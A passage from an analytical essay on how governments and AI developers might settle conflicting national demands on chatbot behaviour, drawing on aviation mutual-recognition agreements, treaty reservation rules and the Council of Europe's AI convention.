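The table gives the most natural result of each view. The third column covers a case in which a ministry starts using the Emirati edition for school materials and for replies to the public, and the edition leaves out criticism without telling anyone. The last column covers a case in which the developer can't remove the correction for women from the weights without training a second model.

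| View | Emirati edition for officials | Same edition used for the public | Separate American and European hiring systems | One hiring system for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the state speaks for its people | Acceptable | Neither government may decide for the other |
| Human rights | Acceptable if officials don't use it against critics | Unacceptable | Acceptable if both protect applicants | Keep the correction if it prevents discrimination |
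| Democratic standing | Official approval counts for little | Official approval counts for little | Acceptable | No winner between two democracies |
| All affected | Residents should have a say | Unacceptable without residents' say | Acceptable if applicants have a say | Applicants on both sides should have a say |
| User choice | Acceptable if officials can use another edition | Unacceptable unless the public can avoid it | Employers may choose only within limits that protect applicants | Same limits |

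All five views allow separate hiring systems, although some attach conditions. None gives Washington authority over a hospital hiring nurses in Lyon, or Brussels authority over an American agency. The views also largely agree about the Emirati edition, since only a version of sovereignty that ignored how a state treats its people would clearly permit using it for the public.

The UAE is a hard case for the claim that the state speaks for its people, because nearly nine-tenths of its residents are foreign nationals with no vote there. Under a theory based on citizenship, "the people" means Emirati citizens, so the government speaks for a small minority of those who live with its decisions. The all-affected principle would also include foreign residents, but then most of the people the state claims to speak for have no formal part in choosing anyone who governs them.

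Limiting the edition to officials makes it easier to accept, but it could still do harm. Rawls's decent society depends on officials who take objections seriously and answer them. An official who relies on a chatbot that omits criticism of the ruling family may never see such objections. The edition could then weaken the consultation that would have justified letting the government choose it. This risk is much smaller if the chatbot drafts letters about food imports than if it summarises complaints.

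The views differ most over the single hiring system. As in the Colorado dispute, there is little to argue about if the correction makes the ranking more accurate, but the moral disagreement remains if it makes the ranking somewhat less accurate. A European court might accept that loss of accuracy to give women equal treatment, while an American agency might think applicants deserve a ranking based only on predicted performance. Human rights law prohibits discrimination, but the two sides disagree about which ranking discriminates.

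### When governments deadlock

If two governments insist on incompatible behaviour, the developer must choose which demand to leave unmet, whether it releases a system or withdraws. Its engineers often make much of that decision earlier, when they choose whether to put a behaviour in the model's weights, which every country gets, or in a local instruction. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell their users not to break local laws, but that rule doesn't settle which law to follow when the laws of two places conflict.

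The developer is unlikely to be neutral between governments, because it has more to lose in some countries than in others. It could favor a rich autocracy's approval over that of a smaller, poorer democracy with a careful approval process. Anyone who believes in the equality of peoples would consider this a bad result. The smaller country may have no response except to block the product.

In principle, the deadlock weakens the human-rights view least, because the Guiding Principles already set out how companies should act when requirements conflict. In practice, the deadlock leaves the company to interpret the rights, apply them and judge its own performance, so the objection about who applies human rights is most serious here.

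Deadlock is also awkward for those who care about democratic standing, because nobody elected the developer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* lists private companies wielding public authority without authorisation as one reason people stop accepting AI-backed power. Better training methods may not help. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions for AI, and concluded that none of them gives a developer political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree.

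The developer may be better placed than any government to consult the people a model affects, because it can contact users in almost every country. But some of the people affected aren't users, such as a job applicant who is rejected by a hiring system and may never have an account with its developer. A developer that asks for comments can also still ignore them.

User choice leaves the developer with more power than it may seem, because the developer decides which options to offer and which one is the default. Many users will never change the default. A company that offered ten political outlooks and preselected one would still have chosen for users who never opened the settings.

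Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that aims such as making AI helpful, honest and harmless are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They propose treating alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with people's competing claims. According to Gabriel's 2020 paper, a good process for choosing principles should favour no party arbitrarily, give detailed guidance, last over time, leave few gaps and include everyone willing to cooperate. A developer acting alone can write detailed and lasting rules, but it can't easily make the process fair or inclusive when it has a financial interest in the outcome and chooses whom to hear.

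A developer in this position can at least keep its decision easy to reverse. If it puts the disputed behaviour in a local instruction and tells users which government asked for it, people in other countries still get the usual answers, and those affected know whom to complain to. The governments can later replace the developer's choice with theirs without waiting for a new model.

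## Agreements that could settle conflicts in advance

A developer has to choose between two governments' demands only when the governments have left the conflict unresolved. Governments could resolve it in advance in at least two ways. They could agree to *mutual recognition*, under which each accepts the other's approval as sufficient for its own market. Or they could negotiate a single statement of how models should behave and agree to follow it.

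### How mutual recognition works

Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell its kettles in Japan. A Canadian laboratory has already tested them, but without an agreement a Japanese laboratory will test them again. Under the modest form of recognition, Japan accepts the Canadian laboratory's report that the kettles meet Japanese rules. Under the full form, Japan accepts kettles that meet Canadian rules instead.

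The modest form works if Japan trusts the Canadian examiners to be competent and honest. The full form also requires the two countries to want the same thing from a kettle. Canadian approval is useful evidence for Japan if both countries want to prevent electric shocks, but Japan couldn't use it to judge the risk of shocks if Canada had written its rules only to save electricity.

### Aircraft certification

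Aviation regulators have relied on one another's work for decades. The main agreement between the United States and the EU, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, has been in force since May 2011. The FAA is the American regulator, and its EU counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Under the agreement, each side accepts the other's findings that an aircraft meets the applicable standards, but that does not mean it accepts the other's standards. The two sides work out detailed terms only where they agree that their rules and practices are "sufficiently compatible", and they list the remaining technical differences in annexes.

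The agreement also gives each regulator ways to check whether its trust in the other is justified. Each may take part in the other's internal quality checks and can expect help inspecting companies on the other's territory. Regulators often delegate part of the examination to private people or to the manufacturers themselves. Each side accepted the delegation system the other had when the agreement began, but it must gain confidence in any newer system before accepting it.

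EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three degrees of reliance on American approvals. Some are valid in Europe without any further step. For others, EASA issues its own approval without repeating the technical work. For the rest, it examines selected points, depending on the risk.

Each side keeps the authority to set its own level of protection and to change its rules over the other's objections. In an emergency, either can act at once, provided it informs the other within 15 days. If the two cannot resolve a disagreement about approvals, either can stop accepting the disputed approvals on 30 days' notice.

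#### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down when the sensor gave false readings. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did.

The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 Max, and EASA had relied heavily on its work. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved, and that EASA would now be more independent.

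About 20 EASA experts spent some 20 months on their own review (EASA, 2020), and the agency ran its own flight tests. The FAA published its clearance in November 2020. EASA issued a separate directive in January 2021, stating that it had not adopted the FAA's directive (EASA, 2021). China had not yet cleared the aircraft.

In the end, the FAA and EASA required the same changes to the aircraft and differed mainly on how pilots should fly it. EASA let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column. Canada's regulator wanted this too, but the FAA had expressly rejected it, according to The Columbian. EASA also temporarily barred the autopilot from certain high-precision landings.

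This is close to the best case for recognition, because both regulators wanted to prevent the same kind of crash and could test their disagreements in a simulator. Even so, one concluded that it had trusted the other too much. Governments that disagree about whether a chatbot may mock a king have no comparable test, because their dispute is about what the chatbot should do.

The regulators were also examining the same aircraft. EASA noted that American and European airlines would fly technically identical planes. Regional variants of a chatbot, however, may differ in the behaviour that officials tested.

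### What governments have agreed about testing AI

The EU's AI Act already allows the modest form of recognition. Under Article 39, in the European Commission's consolidated text, assessment bodies in a foreign country may do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 says the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements, citing the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

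The EU does not appear to have concluded any agreement that lets foreign bodies assess AI systems against European rules. Such an agreement with Canada, for example, would let a Canadian body do the assessment, but meeting Canadian rules would still not be enough in Europe. It would also matter only for high-risk systems that need an outside assessor, so it would not affect a general chatbot.

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post by a law student, goes further and proposes full recognition wherever two countries' rules match in substance, even if their procedures differ. It suggests applying this to AI safety and cybersecurity, and compares the idea to the EU's practice of treating some foreign privacy laws as adequate.

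So far, governments have mostly worked on making their tests comparable. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share good practice in evaluating AI, explore coordinated evaluations and collaborate on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a broader text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). The countries included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

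The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. Officials in one country could then interpret a test done in another without guessing how the examiners had scored it.

The declaration focuses on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and on the loss of human control over AI. It does not address political opinions. Neither the United States nor China signed it or joined an earlier appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had called in September for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards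 and verify compliance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a POLITICO report that the EU's technology commissioner would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

### Which parts of an approval could be recognised

An approval combines several judgments, and governments have the same aims in making some of them. The ratings below are estimates of how well each judgment meets the two conditions.

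| Part of an approval | Do governments want the same thing? | Prospect of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, such as sampling and scoring | Largely | Good |
| Technical documentation | Largely | Good |
| Security against theft and tampering | Yes, but rivals may not trust each other's examiners | Good among allies |
| Safeguards against child sexual abuse material | Nearly always | Good |
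| Correction of bias in hiring | Only where they agree on what counts as bias | Limited |
| Political and historical content | Often not | Very poor |

Governments with opposite values can still use the same test methods. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore asks a chatbot 300 political questions five times each and publishes the 1,500 answers. A Chinese official could search them for answers that harm the national image, and an American official could search them for evasions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Neither government would have to pay for its own test, but they would still reach opposite verdicts.

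Recognising another government's verdict raises a different problem. Under such an agreement, China would have to admit a chatbot to its market because American officials found it truthful, though Chinese officials might object to that truthfulness. Better examiners would not resolve the conflict, because the American finding could already be accurate.

The modest form avoids this problem in principle, because a laboratory in Toronto could test a chatbot against China's rules without sharing China's aims. But China does not publish its official tests, so the laboratory would not know exactly what to test for. Examiners in different countries might also disagree about a phrase like "harming the national image", as the AI judges did over OpenAI's specification.

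Governments also have few AI approvals to recognise at present. The FAA and EASA issue the same kind of certificate, but neither the United States nor the European Union issues anything equivalent to a Chinese filing.

If several states recognised one another's approvals of chatbots, developers could apply to the most lenient one. Aviation limits this by giving the lead to the regulator of the country responsible for an aircraft's design, which for Boeing is the FAA. The same rule for chatbots would give most decisions to the United States and China, which many other governments would want to avoid.

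### One specification for many states

States that cannot accept each other's verdicts on an AI system's values might still negotiate a shared specification and ratify it. A state that ratifies a treaty formally agrees to be bound by it. Whether ratification also expresses the people's approval depends on how the state made the decision.

Imagine a draft of 100 clauses put to 20 states, each of which independently rejects 10% of them. If a clause needs unanimous support, its chance of surviving is

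0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so about 12 clauses remain, although every state liked 90 of the original 100.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that states object independently. Like-minded states tend to reject the same clauses, so their objections overlap and remove fewer clauses in total. If the 20 states formed four blocs of five, and the members of each bloc always agreed, the share of the draft that survives would rise to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Overlap can also be lower than chance, and if ten rivals each rejected a different tenth of the draft, none of it would survive.

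Clauses also differ in how controversial they are. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of rejecting any of 50 uncontroversial clauses and a 19% chance of rejecting any of 50 contested ones. The average is still 10%, but about 42 clauses now survive, about 41 of them uncontroversial. A unanimity rule would probably keep a ban on child abuse images and remove any clause about disputed islands.

#### Majorities and reservations

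If a simple majority were enough, nearly all 100 clauses would pass, and each state would be bound, on average, by ten clauses it had rejected. States may accept losing some votes in return for winning others, but a permanent minority has less reason to. If 11 states share a religion that the other nine do not, those nine could lose every vote on how a chatbot should discuss it.

Treaties normally bind only the states that have accepted them, so states would have to agree to majority voting beforehand. A state could still refuse to join, or leave after being outvoted, and the developer would face the same conflict again.

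The usual compromise is a *reservation*, which lets a state join a treaty but exclude or change the effect of certain clauses for itself. Articles 19 to 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set the general rules. Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation when it signs or ratifies, unless the treaty prohibits it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

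Other states may accept the reservation or object to it under Article 20, and a state that stays silent for a year normally counts as having accepted it. If a state objects, the rest of the treaty usually still applies between it and the reserving state. Under Article 21, if the reserving state exempts itself from a clause, a state that accepts the reservation gets the same exemption in its dealings with the reserving state.

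Reciprocity discourages reservations to treaties in which states exchange benefits, such as extradition treaties. It has little force when states owe the duty to users at home. If Thailand reserved the right to restrict criticism of its king, Australia would gain a matching exemption towards Thailand but would have no use for it, because the people Australia wants to protect are in Australia.

The table applies the three rules to the first example, with 20 states and independent objections.

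| Rule | Clauses that bind all 20 states | Clauses that bind a typical state | What happens to a state that objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | About 12 | About 12 | It removes the clause for everyone |
| Simple majority | Almost 100 | Almost 100 | The clause binds it anyway |
| Reservations to any clause | About 12 | About 90 | It is exempt from the clause |

Reservations therefore keep more of the text in force without increasing the number of clauses that all the states accept. Any two states would share about 81 clauses, but a developer that wanted one model for all 20 states could still rely on only 12.

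### A common core with local additions

These figures support a short core that every state accepts, with additions that each state declares for its own territory. OpenAI's red lines and country editions together form a private version of this design. A minimum set of human rights would be the obvious candidate for the core.

As before, let K(x) be the set of responses to request x that the core permits, and let Lᵢ(x) be the set that state i's additions permit. A user in state i should get a response that belongs to both sets. This works if K(x) ∩ Lᵢ(x) is never empty and only one state's additions apply to each exchange.

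The second condition, which concerns reach, may be the most useful thing states could agree on. If all 20 accepted that their additions cover only people on their own territory, those additions could not come into strict conflict in an ordinary private conversation, even if the states shared no values. For example, the chatbot could refuse to write a flyer about the Thai king for a user in Bangkok but write it for a user in Brisbane.

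Some governments already have reasons to want such a clause. The FTC's chairman objected to applying foreign speech rules to Americans, and an Australian judge declined to let an official decide what people elsewhere could watch. Thailand would have to give up its claim over chatbot users abroad, but in return could ask other parties not to punish companies for following its rules inside Thailand. AI agents that act in several countries, and documents read in several countries, would need further rules.

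States would also have to keep their additions out of shared weights. For China, that would mean judging the service after filtering instead of before. Each state should publish its additions so that developers know what to build and users know which restrictions apply to them. Publication would be a real drawback for a government that relies on unwritten expectations.

The greatest weakness of the design is that states' additions can cancel the core. Suppose the core protects criticism of governments and one state adds an exception for public order. A court or committee would have to decide whether the exception is narrow enough, and a state that expects to lose will resist giving it that power. Negotiators can avoid the argument by writing a vague core, but a vague core would settle very few conflicts.

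### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest existing text is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), a binding treaty that opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Unlike the drafts imagined above, it applies to states rather than models.

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not China. Albania was the latest to sign, in June, and only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

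The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. Four more signatories, including at least three member states, must ratify the convention, which would then take effect about three months later.

The convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers with its constituent states. The negotiators put much of the convention's flexibility into the text itself. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which.

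The declarations already differ on how to cover private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Parties may also give people more protection than the convention requires, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

The convention's shared principles cover human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Parties must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and the preamble opposes the use of AI for censorship that violates human rights law. These provisions count against a chatbot that covertly promotes a ruling family. But they set no standard for judging a particular answer, and the governments most likely to want such a chatbot have not signed.

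Among signatories, the conflict over the hiring system is a better test. Article 10 requires measures to ensure that AI respects equality and the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". A European regulator could cite European law to defend the correction for women, an American agency could cite American law to oppose it, and both could claim to be applying Article 10. No court would decide between them, because the parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

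The parties could make Article 10 more specific by amending it. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.
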